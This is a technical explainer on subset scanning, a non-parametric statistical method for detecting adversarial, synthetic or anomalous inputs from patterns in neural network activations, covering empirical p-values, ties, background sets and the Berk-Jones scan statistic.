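# Subset scanning with non-parametric scan statistics for finding anomalous patterns in neural network activations

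## What subset scanning looks for inside a network

Subset scanning is a statistical method for finding the part of a data set that differs most from normal. In a neural network, it finds the group of internal units whose responses to an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, would be most unusual, taken together, if the input were ordinary. The method came out of disease surveillance, where the data are hospital visits and medicine sales. Researchers have used it on neural networks since 2018, at first to detect inputs that someone had tampered with.

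### Nodes, activations and abnormal inputs

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input as a list of numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel), and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for "stop sign" and for every other possible label. Each layer is made up of nodes. A node combines the numbers it receives into a single number, called its activation for that input. A layer of J nodes turns every input into J activations.

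A neural network produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike its training data. A classifier trained on road signs will label a photograph of a sofa as some road sign, and its scores may look no different from those for a real sign. Networks can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. *Detecting adversarial attacks via subset scanning of autoencoder activations and reconstruction error*, by Cintas, Speakman and colleagues, lists self-driving cars, robotics and financial services as applications where altered inputs create a security risk.

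A network's output may not show that anything is wrong, so subset scanning examines the activations. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection* (2020), which applies the method to speech recognition, states the premise that if an anomaly is present, at least some subset of the activations will systematically look extreme. This is an empirical assumption, and the method would miss an input that fools the network while every node stays within its ordinary range.

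Subset scanning measures how extreme an activation is by comparing it with activations at the same node from a background set of M inputs assumed to be normal. The null hypothesis is that the tested input comes from the same source as the background set. If it holds, the tested input's activation at any node should look like one more draw from the background activations at that node.

### Why search over groups of nodes

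*Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) gives the example of a 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals in a city. Each hospital's count is too noisy for the rise to stand out, and the unaffected hospitals dilute it in the citywide total, so an analyst who checks only individual hospitals or only the total may miss the outbreak.

The same thing can happen inside a network, for example in a layer of 1,000 nodes with a background set of several thousand normal inputs. Each node's empirical p-value is, apart from a small correction, the share of background inputs that produced an activation at least as large as the tested input's. A p-value of 0.5 means the activation is near the median, and 0.005 means only one normal input in 200 reaches it. For a normal input, the 1,000 p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker's changes might push up 15 of the nodes, giving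 each a p-value just under 0.005, and leave the other 985 as they were.

Averaging the p-values over the layer does not reveal this. For a normal input, the mean p-value is 0.5, and if the nodes vary independently, this mean has a standard deviation of about 0.009. The 15 raised nodes lower the mean to about 0.493, which is less than one standard deviation below 0.5.

Looking for single extreme nodes also fails. With 1,000 nodes, a normal input has on average five p-values under 0.005 and one under 0.001 by chance. A detector that flagged every input with a p-value under 0.005 would flag more than 99% of normal inputs.

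Counting how many nodes fall at or below a threshold, written α, does bring the pattern out, provided that the threshold suits it:

| Threshold α | Nodes at or below α, normal input | Standard deviation | Nodes at or below α, altered input | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 15.8 | 508 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 6.9 | 64 | 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 2.2 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

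At a threshold of 0.005, 20 nodes qualify in the altered input, compared with five in a normal input. If the nodes were independent, fewer than one normal input in a million would have that many. At looser thresholds the extra nodes are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and at 0.0005 none of the 15 extra nodes qualifies. The right threshold depends on the attack, which nobody knows beforehand, so a scan tries many thresholds and keeps the group of nodes with the highest score. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) lets the threshold α vary so that the same statistic can detect a few highly anomalous p-values, a larger number of subtly anomalous ones, or anything in between.

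In this example, about five of the 20 nodes with p-values at or below 0.005 are there by chance, and their p-values don't distinguish them from the 15 that the attacker moved.

This example is also easier than a real network would be, because the nodes of a real layer tend to rise and fall together. McFowland and colleagues note that the expected number of p-values at or below α is the same whether or not the p-values are independent. But the spread around that number is wider when nodes move together. Some normal inputs will then have far more low p-values than the standard deviations in the table allow for, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds.

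### The procedure and its two outputs

A scan of a single input has five steps.

1. **Collect background activations.** Run the M background inputs through the network and record the activation of every node in the chosen layer. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), where the aim was to pick out artificially generated images, the background consisted of images known to be real.
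2. **Convert to p-values.** Run the tested input through the same network and rank its activation at each node against the M background activations there.
3. **Score sets of nodes.** Compare the number of p-values at or below α in a set with the number that evenly spread p-values would give, which is α times the size of the set. A non-parametric scan statistic turns the excess into a score and takes the best value over all thresholds up to a limit, α_max.
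4. **Search for the highest-scoring set.** A layer of 1,000 nodes has 2^1000 subsets, a number with 302 digits. The top-k guarantee, a mathematical result about these scores, makes it enough to rank the nodes and score 1,000 sets at each threshold.
5. **Compare with the scores of normal inputs.** Scan further normal inputs, kept out of the background set, in exactly the same way, and see where the tested input's score falls among theirs.

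The last step matters because the search finds a high-scoring subset even for a normal input, by grouping the few low p-values that such an input also has. A score therefore has to be judged against the scores that normal inputs reach under the same search. This comparison also accounts for nodes whose activations are correlated, since they are correlated for normal inputs too.

Subset scanning outputs a score and a set of nodes. The score measures how far the input departs from the background, and an operator can use it to reject the input or send it to a person for review. The set identifies where in the layer the departure occurs, so an investigator can check, for instance, whether two suspicious images produce anomalous activations at the same nodes. The method requires no examples of attacks and does not change the network.

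Researchers usually measure how well the scores separate anomalous inputs from normal ones with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three normal inputs score 10, 12 and 15, and two anomalous inputs score 14 and 20, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC does not depend on a choice of cut-off, it does not show how many false alarms a particular cut-off would cause. When anomalies are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

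### What "non-parametric" rules out and what it still assumes

A parametric method assumes that normal data follow a particular distribution, such as the Gaussian bell curve or, for counts, the Poisson distribution. It estimates the distribution's parameters and calculates how improbable an observation is. Activations often fit such distributions badly. Many networks replace each node's negative outputs with zero, so a node may give exactly zero for most inputs and a large number for a few. Other networks use functions that limit every output to between −1 and 1. A bell curve fitted to a node that usually gives zero would misjudge how improbable its large activations are, and those are the activations of interest.

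Ranking avoids the problem because 1% of background activations fall in the top 1%, whatever their distribution. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) concludes that the same scan therefore works across different types of layers and activation functions.

The method therefore depends on a clean background set. McFowland and colleagues assume that their training data contain no anomalous patterns, though they allow an analyst to learn what is normal from the test data if anomalies make up a very small proportion of them. Contamination makes the scan less sensitive. If 3% of the background images are adversarial and produce the highest activations at some node, a new adversarial image of the same kind may get a p-value as high as 0.03 there instead of one near zero, so the node would no longer count as significant at strict thresholds.

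The background set also has to be representative. If it consists of daytime street scenes, a harmless photograph taken at night may well score high. The scan would be correct, since the photograph does differ from the background, but the score does not indicate whether that difference is dangerous.

### From disease clusters to network nodes

Scan statistics began with the question of how many events to expect in the busiest week of a year, whenever that week falls, if the events occur at random. Joseph Naus worked on such problems in his 1963 doctoral thesis and in 1965 papers on clusters of points along a line and in two dimensions. *Scan Statistics* (Glaz, Pozdnyakov and Wallenstein, 2009), a volume in his honour, treats this work as the start of the field.

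The same question arises in disease mapping. In 1959 Choynowski looked for unusual numbers of brain tumours by testing each city on a map separately. Abolhassani and Prates (2021), in *An up-to-date review of scan statistics*, criticise this approach because many separate tests produce false positives and a cluster can only follow city borders. Kulldorff and Nagarwalla avoided both problems in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995), which they illustrated with leukaemia cases in upstate New York. They moved circles of varying size over the map, took the circle whose excess of cases was least compatible with chance, and compared its score with the best scores from 999 simulated maps in which everyone had the same risk. The fifth step of a network scan follows the same logic. Kulldorff's 1997 paper set out the general method, the spatial scan statistic.

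These methods relied on parametric models of the counts. In *A Nonparametric Scan Statistic for Multivariate Disease Surveillance* (2007), Neill and Lingwall replaced the model with empirical p-values, ranking each day's figures against past days at the same place. They tested the method on simulated outbreaks added to data from a single county, Allegheny in Pennsylvania, at a false alarm rate of one a month. Where a Poisson model described the data adequately, the new method detected outbreaks half a day sooner than a Poisson scan on emergency department visits and 0.3 days later on medicine sales. On simulated yes-or-no sensor readings, which a Poisson model describes badly, it detected them 0.7 days sooner.

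Circular search areas miss long or irregular clusters, and checking every possible set of places is feasible only for the smallest maps. Neill proved in 2012 that for many parametric scores, the best set can be found by ranking the places. Neill's encyclopedia entry, *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection*, reports that this takes about 40 milliseconds for 97 zip codes in Allegheny County, while an exhaustive search would take roughly 10^20 years.

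A year later McFowland and colleagues proved that non-parametric scores allow the same shortcut, and they extended the method from maps to tables with records as rows and attributes as columns. The scan looks for a group of records that are unusual in the same few attributes. One of their examples is a series of pineapple shipments from one country, each somewhat too heavy because smugglers have hollowed out the fruit and filled it with drugs. A single heavy shipment means little, so the scan looks for the pattern across the group.

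A network's activations form a table of this kind, with inputs as rows and nodes as columns. Activations are numbers, so they can be ranked directly, whereas McFowland and colleagues worked with categories, such as ports and commodities, and had to fit a probability model to estimate how unlikely each entry was before they could rank it. Speakman and colleagues applied subset scanning to activations in 2018, in *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations*. Speakman et al. (2020), in *Deep Mining*, then scanned many images at once for subsets that are "weird together", meaning that they share larger-than-expected activations at the same nodes. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, to audit whether a model's internal states encode patterns such as hallucinations.

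## Turning activations into p-values

The activations in a layer have no common scale. One node might output values between 0 and 0.3 while another outputs values in the hundreds, so an activation of 5 would be unusual only at the first. A scan counts unusual nodes across the whole layer, so "unusual" has to mean the same thing at every node. The empirical p-value makes nodes comparable by replacing each activation with its rank among the background activations at the same node.

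### The formula and why it works for any distribution

For a tested input, the p-value at a node is

p = (number of background activations at least as large as the tested one + 1) / (M + 1)

If 11 of 999 background inputs produce an activation at least as large as the tested input's, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012. Adding 1 to both counts includes the tested input in its own comparison group. It also prevents a p-value of zero, which would imply that a normal input could never produce such an activation.

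These p-values are uniform if the M + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If no two activations are equal, then under the null hypothesis the tested activation is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the largest) to M + 1. If its rank is k, then k − 1 background activations exceed it and p is k/(M + 1). So p is equally likely to take each of the values 1/(M + 1), 2/(M + 1) and so on up to 1, whatever the shape of the node's distribution.

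The same formula appears in work on conformal p-values, which rank an outlier detector's output instead of a node's activation. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) bounds the probability that a normal input's p-value is at or below a threshold when the threshold falls between two possible p-values. With 99 background inputs and a threshold of 0.025, this probability is between 0.02 and 0.025.

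Exchangeability can fail if the network was trained on the background inputs, because it may respond differently to them than to new inputs. Cintas and colleagues scanned an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) and took their 7,000 background images from the validation set, not the training data.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the background sets an operator might have collected. At a threshold of 0.05, a node flags 5% of normal inputs on average, but with 99 background inputs this share varies between background sets with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. With 999 background inputs, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an operator with an unlucky background set may get systematically misleading p-values.

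They also show that two normal inputs ranked against the same background have slightly correlated p-values, with a correlation of 1/(M + 2). The effect of this correlation grows with the number of inputs. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting, but it does so 20.5% of the time on a large batch of normal inputs three times the size of the background set. The operator can avoid this error by comparing a scan's scores with those of other normal inputs ranked against the same background.

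### Ties and p-value ranges

Ties upset the ranking argument. If a node gives the same output for every input, every background activation is at least as large as the tested one, and p is always 1. McFowland and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the single p-value with a range. Let N_beat be the number of background activations strictly larger than the tested one, and N_tie the number equal to it. The p-value range is then

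[N_beat / (M + 1), (N_beat + N_tie + 1) / (M + 1)]

The upper end of the range is the single p-value described earlier. For the node with constant output, the range runs from 0 to 1, so it provides no evidence for or against an anomaly.

Speakman and colleagues give a small example in their 2018 paper where the background activations are −1, −1, 0.2 and 0.75, so M + 1 is 5.

| Tested activation | N_beat | N_tie | p-value range | Share of the range at or below 0.5 |
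|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2/5 to 3/5 | 1/2 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 | 2/5 to 1 | 1/6 |

The last column shows how much each range adds to the count of significant p-values at a threshold of 0.5. A range that straddles the threshold counts partially.

If ties are broken at random, the tested activation is again equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places, and any of the N_tie + 1 places within a tied group. A number drawn at random from the p-value range is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, and the share of the range at or below α averages α over normal inputs. McFowland and colleagues state this as a large-sample result, but it holds at any M when the activations are exchangeable.

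Ties matter most with the ReLU function (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative output with zero. If a node outputs zero for 900 of 999 background inputs, a tested activation of zero has a single p-value of 1 and a p-value range from 0.099 to 1. In a layer of 1,000 such nodes, a normal input should have 200 p-values at or below 0.2. With single p-values it has about 100, one for each node with a positive output. An anomalous input that activates 180 nodes also falls short of 200, so the scan finds no excess at this threshold. With ranges, each zero adds about 0.11 to the count, so the anomalous input's count is about 272, above the expected 200.

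Single p-values would show the same anomaly at a threshold of 0.1, where the count is 180 and the expected count is 100. The bias affects only thresholds above the share of normal inputs that activate the node. That share varies by node, so no single threshold avoids the bias for every node in a layer.

For this reason, Speakman and colleagues used a network with tanh nodes in 2018. The outputs of these nodes vary continuously between −1 and 1 and are rarely equal, except when strongly negative or positive outputs round to −1 or 1. Cintas and colleagues scanned ReLU layers but kept only the upper end of each range, which they describe as a simplifying assumption. Rateike and colleagues draw one number at random from the range. This restores the uniform distribution, but two scans of the same input can give different scores.

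### Upper tail, lower tail or both

The formula treats only large activations as unusual, but an anomaly may also lower an activation by removing whatever the node normally responds to. Counting the background activations that are at most as large as the tested one gives a lower-tail p-value, which is small when the activation is unusually low. Doubling the smaller of the upper-tail and lower-tail p-values, up to a maximum of 1, gives a two-sided p-value.

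Two-sided p-values reduce sensitivity when all the shifts go the same way. In the earlier example, an attack raises 15 of 1,000 nodes to upper-tail p-values just under 0.005. Their two-sided p-values are just under 0.01, so the threshold must rise from 0.005 to 0.01 to include them. About ten nodes then fall below the threshold by chance instead of five, and the excess drops from 6.7 standard deviations to 4.7. In ReLU layers, lower-tail p-values are useless at nodes that usually output zero, because they can't be small. At the node with 900 zeros, the minimum is 0.901.

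Rateike and colleagues observed shifts in both directions in language models and tried two ways to handle them. One runs separate upper-tail and lower-tail scans and combines the statements they flag. The other scans two-sided p-values three times, removing the flagged statements after each pass. They tested both on 800 statements about cities, a tenth of them false, using activations from layer 20 of OPT, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The separate scans found about 60% of the false statements, and 45% of the statements they flagged were false. The two-sided scans found 73% of the false statements, but only 16% of the statements they flagged were false.

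Much of this gap may arise because the three passes flagged 48% of all statements, while the separate scans flagged 13%. For toxic text, the same paper gives results for a single two-sided pass. When a tenth of the texts were toxic, about 14% of the texts each method flagged at layer 24 were toxic, but the separate scans found 43% of the toxic texts and the two-sided pass found 37%. At layer 28 the separate scans did better on both measures. This favours separate scans, but by a smaller margin than in the first comparison.

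Anyone reproducing earlier results should check the formula in the original paper. Rateike and colleagues describe previous scans as left-tailed in their main text but as right-tailed in their appendix. Cintas and colleagues give the upper-tail formula.

### Nodes with two peaks

Unusual activations in the middle of the distribution don't get small p-values from either tail. Cintas and colleagues report that the distribution of activations in some layers has two peaks. Suppose a node outputs about 0.1 for half of all normal inputs and about 0.9 for the other half. An activation of 0.5 is unlike either group, but its upper-tail and lower-tail p-values are both about 0.5.

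A density-based p-value can detect it. The operator estimates the density of normal activations around each value and ranks the tested activation by that density, so a value in a sparse region gets a low p-value wherever the region is. McFowland and colleagues' method for tables already ranked likelihoods this way. The ranking argument holds for any score, so it still applies here as long as the operator estimates the density from inputs outside the background set.

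Some p-values computed from a density estimate are still tail p-values. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (Akumu, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) includes a baseline that fits a smooth curve to each node's background activations and uses the area to the right of the tested activation as the p-value. This baseline would also give 0.5 for an activation in the gap.

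### A separate background for each predicted class

Two peaks in a node's activations may reflect two kinds of input. For example, a node that responds to wheels has high activations for trucks and low ones for animals. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a truck. A low activation at this node would be ordinary among all background images but very unusual among those the network labels as trucks, so a lower-tail p-value computed from only the truck-labeled images would be small.

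The operator has to sort the background by predicted class, not true class, because the true class of a tested input is unknown and the inputs are exchangeable only if the same rule selects the tested input and the background. Separate backgrounds also protect against a change in the mix of inputs. If trucks make up 10% of a pooled background but 60% of the tested images, many harmless trucks will have low p-values at the wheel nodes.

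The disadvantage is that each background is smaller. Dividing 10,000 inputs equally among ten classes leaves 1,000 for each, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/10,001 to 1/1,001. With 1,000 classes, each has only ten inputs, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, which is too coarse for most scans.

### Which layer to read

An anomaly that is obvious in one layer may not appear in another. In the autoencoder that Cintas and colleagues scanned, the first layers separated altered images from clean ones far better than the layers near the compressed middle. Rateike and colleagues chose language-model layers near the output because they believed these encode higher-level information. With text, the user also has to choose which position in the sentence to take activations from. For the language model BERT, Rateike and colleagues used the 768 activations at a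 marker that precedes each sentence, since these often summarize it.

The number of nodes in a layer is a poor measure of how much evidence the layer provides. A convolutional layer that applies 16 filters to a 32-by-32-pixel image can have 16,384 nodes, many of which respond to overlapping patches. An upsampling layer enlarges an image by repeating its values, so it also repeats the p-values. This adds significant p-values without adding evidence, and the operator has to rely on the comparison with normal inputs to correct for it.

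Choosing the layer by its results is a subtler problem, because trying every layer on known attacks and keeping the best uses labelled anomalies, which the method is supposed to do without. Akumu and colleagues, for example, used the layer that earlier papers had found most discriminating for each task. It would be fairer to fix the layer beforehand, or to choose it on one kind of attack and report results on another.

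### Cleaning the background set

Anomalies in the background set usually make p-values too large. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, observed this effect on nine data sets, using detectors that give each input one score, and derived a bound on its size. Suppose the background holds 950 normal and 50 anomalous inputs, and 10 of the 20 highest-ranked inputs are anomalous. A normal input then gets a p-value of 0.02 or less at most about 1% of the time instead of 2%, and a new anomaly has to be more extreme to get a p-value that low.

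Anomalies in the background set that lower a node's activation instead make its upper-tail p-values slightly too small. If these anomalies make up 3% of the set, each p-value falls by at most about 3% of its value.

Discarding the highest-scoring background inputs without checking them makes matters worse, because some normal inputs then get p-values that are too small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs are anomalous and score highest. Removing the top 50 also removes the 30 highest-scoring normal inputs. About 3% of new normal inputs will then score higher than everything that remains, and each will get a p-value of about 0.001. Bashari and colleagues recommend that a person inspect the highest-scoring inputs, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. In their experiments, this improved detection without raising the false-positive rate above its target.

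Their analysis covers one score per input, but a scan uses one activation per node for each input. An operator could adapt the idea by scanning each background input against the others and inspecting the inputs that score highest. Deleting the largest activations at each node would repeat the mistake of blind trimming across the layer.

### The smallest possible p-value

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), and every activation above the background maximum gets it, however large the activation is. P-value ranges do not distinguish between these activations either, since all of them get the range from 0 to 1/(M + 1).

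With 999 background inputs and 1,000 nodes, a normal input has on average one node at this floor. A single very large activation therefore leaves the set of p-values looking ordinary, and a simple check for values outside the normal range would detect it more easily. Ranking works with any distribution but discards the size of a deviation, so the method suits anomalies that affect many nodes.

A larger background set lowers the smallest possible p-value, but making it ten times smaller requires about ten times as many inputs. Fitting a curve to the tail could distinguish an activation slightly above the background maximum from one far above it, but only by assuming the distribution's shape where there are no data to check it. The smooth curves in Akumu and colleagues' baseline do not extend past the background maximum, so any activation at or above it also gets a p-value of 1/(M + 1).

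### Storing the background activations

Storing a background set of 9,000 inputs and 96,800 nodes, at 4 bytes per activation, takes 9,000 × 96,800 × 4 bytes, or about 3.5 GB of memory. If the operator sorts each node's activations once, finding the rank of a new activation takes about 14 comparisons.

An upper-tail scan that uses single p-values and no threshold above 0.05 needs only the 450 largest background activations at each node, because a test activation lower than all of them has a p-value over 0.05. Storing only these reduces 3.5 GB to about 174 MB without changing the scan's result.

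Akumu and colleagues replace the stored activations with a histogram for each node, which contains only the bin edges and the number of background activations in each bin. A value that accounts for more than 10% of the activations, such as zero at a ReLU node, gets its own bin. Standard rules set the number of other bins, up to ten. Tested activations in the same bin all get the same p-value range, as if they were tied with every background activation in that bin.

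For example, suppose 100 background activations fall into four bins holding 50, 30, 15 and 5, from lowest to highest. A tested activation in the third bin has 5 background activations above its bin and 15 in it, so its p-value range is 5/101 to 21/101. The formulas printed in the paper give a minimum of 95/101 and a maximum of 81/101. The minimum is larger than the maximum, and both values describe the lower tail, contrary to the paper's definition, so implementations should follow the definition instead.

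At about two dozen numbers per node, histograms for 96,800 nodes would take less than 10 MB. The measured savings are much smaller. Akumu and colleagues ran 500 background inputs through an image-generating network and compared histograms with full storage:

| Nodes | Memory, full storage | Memory, histograms | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 668.9 MB | 484.0 MB | 28% |
| 20,000 | 767.7 MB | 535.4 MB | 30% |
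| 32,768 | 834.1 MB | 569.8 MB | 32% |

The activations of 500 inputs at 1,000 nodes occupy only 2 MB at 4 bytes each, yet the first row shows a saving of 185 MB. The measurements must therefore include memory used for other purposes, so they are a poor guide to the saving for a background of 9,000 inputs, where the activations would use most of the memory.

Histograms also save time. Computing p-values from them took 0.009 seconds regardless of the background's size, compared with 0.033 seconds for ranking against the whole background. Building the histograms for 32,768 nodes took 34 seconds, while fitting smooth curves took about 40 minutes.

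Binning lowers the resolution of the p-values, including the smallest ones, on which detection depends most. If a node has bell-shaped activations and 9,000 background inputs, the highest of ten equal-width bins holds roughly 14 of them. The smallest p-value range then runs from 0 to about 0.0016, compared with 0 to 0.0001 without binning.

Akumu and colleagues report that histograms matched full ranking in detection power, measured by AUROC, for finding adversarial images, creative images and invalid molecules. They also compared the two sets of p-values with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and found average gaps of 0.04 to 0.06, which they take as evidence that the distributions are similar. The AUROC results are better evidence that histograms preserve the information a scan uses, because a gap of 0.04 could occur even if every p-value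 below 0.04 were lost.

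## Scoring a set of nodes against the uniform reference

Once every node has a p-value or a p-value range, the scan can score a set of nodes by comparing its number of significant p-values with the number expected for a normal input.

### Counting significant p-values

For a set S, N(S) is the number of p-values in the set, and N_α(S) is the number of those p-values at or below α. When the scan examines a single input, N(S) equals the number of nodes in S.

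With p-value ranges, each node adds the share of its range that lies at or below α. If the range runs from p_min to p_max, that share is

(α − p_min) / (p_max − p_min), clipped to between 0 and 1

Without clipping, a range entirely above α would add a negative number, and a range entirely below α would add more than 1. N_α(S) is the sum of the shares, so it is not always a whole number.

Suppose an input's activations at two nodes are compared with those of 49 background inputs. At the first node, 3 background activations are larger than the tested one and 9 are equal to it, so the p-value range runs from 3/50 to 13/50, or 0.06 to 0.26. At the second, 6 are larger and 9 are equal, which gives 0.12 to 0.32. Each node adds the fraction of its range that lies below α. At α = 0.2, the first node adds (0.2 − 0.06)/(0.26 − 0.06) = 0.7 and the second adds 0.4. For the set S containing both nodes,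 N(S) is 2 and N_α(S) is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

Since each share averages α under the null hypothesis, the expected value of N_α(S) is αN(S), or 0.4 for these two nodes. Dependence between nodes does not change this expected value, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If two nodes always had the same p-value, both would be significant with probability α and neither with probability 1 − α, so the expected count would still be 2α.

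The argument requires the operator to fix the set before looking at the p-values. A set of every node with a p-value at or below α has N_α(S) = N(S) for any input, normal or not. Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, show this effect in scans that search a graph for connected groups. In one graph of 7,066 nodes with no anomaly, they expect the highest-scoring connected group of 900 nodes to have about 70% of its p-values below 0.09.

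### The general score and what varying the threshold gains

A non-parametric scan statistic has the form

F(S) = max over α of φ(α, N_α(S), N(S))

where α ranges from 0 to α_max and φ is a function that compares the observed count with the expected one. Different choices of φ give different statistics.

The table shows why the score takes the maximum over α. It compares two anomalies in a layer of 1,000 nodes. The whole layer is scored as one set with the Berk-Jones statistic, the usual choice of φ. The first anomaly is the attack described earlier, which gives 15 nodes p-values just under 0.005. The second weakly affects 100 nodes, spreading their p-values evenly between 0 and 0.2.

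| Threshold α | Expected count | Count, 15 extreme nodes | Score | Count, 100 slightly unusual nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 20 | 12.8 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 64 | 1.9 | 70 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 212 | 0.4 | 280 | 18.4 |

A detector with α fixed at 0.2 would miss the first anomaly, and one with α fixed at 0.005 would miss the second.

Even an operator who knew the size of the anomaly might guess the wrong threshold, because the best one can lie well above the anomalous mean. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, studied large collections of measurements that follow a standard bell curve, except for a small fraction with a higher mean. They proved that when the shift is small, the most informative threshold approaches twice the higher mean as the collection grows, because normal values become scarce faster than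 anomalous ones further out in the tail. If 1,000 of a million measurements have a mean of 2 instead of 0, a threshold of 2 (α of about 0.023) gives an excess of 3.2 standard deviations, while a threshold of 3.5 (α of about 0.0002) gives 4.4.

### The Berk-Jones statistic

The Berk-Jones statistic is a log-likelihood ratio. It measures how much better one description of the p-values fits than another.

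Under the null hypothesis, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. Under the alternative, the density has two steps, with height f1 from 0 to α and a lower height f2 from α to 1. Let β be the probability that a p-value is at or below α under the alternative. The areas of the two steps are αf1 = β and (1 − α)f2 = 1 − β, so f1 = β/α and f2 = (1 − β)/(1 − α).

If the p-values are independent, the likelihood of the whole set is the product of their densities. The uniform density contributes a factor of 1 for each p-value, so the likelihood ratio is

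(β/α)^N_α × ((1 − β)/(1 − α))^(N − N_α)

where N and N_α are short for N(S) and N_α(S). Its logarithm is

N_α ln(β/α) + (N − N_α) ln((1 − β)/(1 − α))

The value of β is unknown, so the statistic uses the one that fits best. The derivative with respect to β is N_α/β − (N − N_α)/(1 − β), which is zero when β equals the observed share x = N_α/N. Substituting x for β gives

φ_BJ = N × [x ln(x/α) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))]

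The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed share x and the expected share α, with 0 ln 0 counted as zero. McFowland, Somanchi and Neill (2018), in *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, derive the same formula from the count alone by comparing a binomial distribution with success probability α to one with success probability β.

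The alternative requires β to be greater than α because the scan is meant to detect an excess of low p-values. When x is at or below α, the log-likelihood ratio falls as β rises above α, so the set's score is zero, the value of the ratio at β = α. An implementation has to include this rule explicitly. Otherwise, ten nodes with no significant p-values at α = 0.2 would score 10 ln(1/0.8), or 2.23, while ten nodes with exactly the expected two would score zero. Wang and colleagues include the rule in their definition. McFowland and colleagues omit it from their printed formula, but their alternative density implies it because f1 is greater than f2.

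The two-step density treats all p-values at or below α alike. At α = 0.005, for example, a p-value of 0.0001 counts the same as one of 0.004. Real anomalies are unlikely to produce p-values whose density has such a sharp step, but according to Wang and colleagues, it is enough that for some α, anomalous p-values fall below α with probability greater than α.

With p-value ranges, N_α can be fractional, although a binomial count must be a whole number. The formula still has a likelihood interpretation. Suppose we draw one p-value at random from each range. For any fixed β, the log-likelihood ratio is linear in the number of significant draws, so its average over all possible draws is the same expression with N_α in place of that number. The Berk-Jones score is the maximum of this average over β.

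If the nodes are independent and the set and threshold are fixed, the probability that a normal input has a given number of extreme nodes or more is at most e^(−score), by the Chernoff bound. The score of 12.8 for the 15 extreme nodes in the table corresponds to a probability of at most one in 380,000. The bound does not apply once the search has chosen the set or the threshold.

### Two nodes worked by hand

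In the two-node example at α = 0.2, the counts of 0.7 and 0.4 add up to 1.1, so the observed share is 1.1/2 = 0.55. The divergence is

0.55 ln(0.55/0.2) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.8) = 0.556 − 0.259 = 0.297

Multiplying the unrounded value by two nodes gives a score of about 0.595. For the first node alone, the share is 0.7 and the score is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) = 0.877 − 0.294 = 0.583

The second node alone scores 0.105. The pair therefore scores slightly higher than either node alone, even though adding the second node lowers the share from 0.7 to 0.55. If the second node's count were 0.39, the pair would score 0.579, less than the first node alone, even though 0.39 is nearly twice the expected 0.2.

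These are the best scores if α_max is 0.2. If α_max is 0.32 or higher, the pair scores highest at α = 0.32. Both ranges then lie entirely at or below the threshold, so the share is 1 and the score is 2 ln(1/0.32), or 2.28.

### The limit on the threshold

McFowland and colleagues recommend a lower α_max when the operator expects the anomalies to be more extreme. This choice matters more than it appears to in the table of whole-layer scores, because the search can also discard nodes that are not significant. If all N p-values in a set are at or below α, the set's Berk-Jones score is N ln(1/α). In the attack on 15 nodes, the 20 nodes with p-values at or below 0.005 score 20 ln 200, or 106. The 64 nodes with p-values at or below 0.05 score 64 ln 20, or 192, although 49 of them have p-values that low only by chance.

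A scan with α_max at 0.05 would therefore report roughly those 64 nodes, with a score of 192. A normal input with 50 nodes at or below 0.05 would score 150, which is not much lower. With α_max at 0.005, the first input would score 106 and the normal input about 26. Wang and colleagues, who try 18 values of α from 0.001 to 0.09, find the same bias towards loose thresholds in their graphs.

### Higher Criticism and Kolmogorov-Smirnov

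Higher Criticism began with a story that the statistician John Tukey told in class notes in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance. Tukey proposed measuring the difference in standard deviations:

φ_HC = (N_α − αN) / √(Nα(1 − α))

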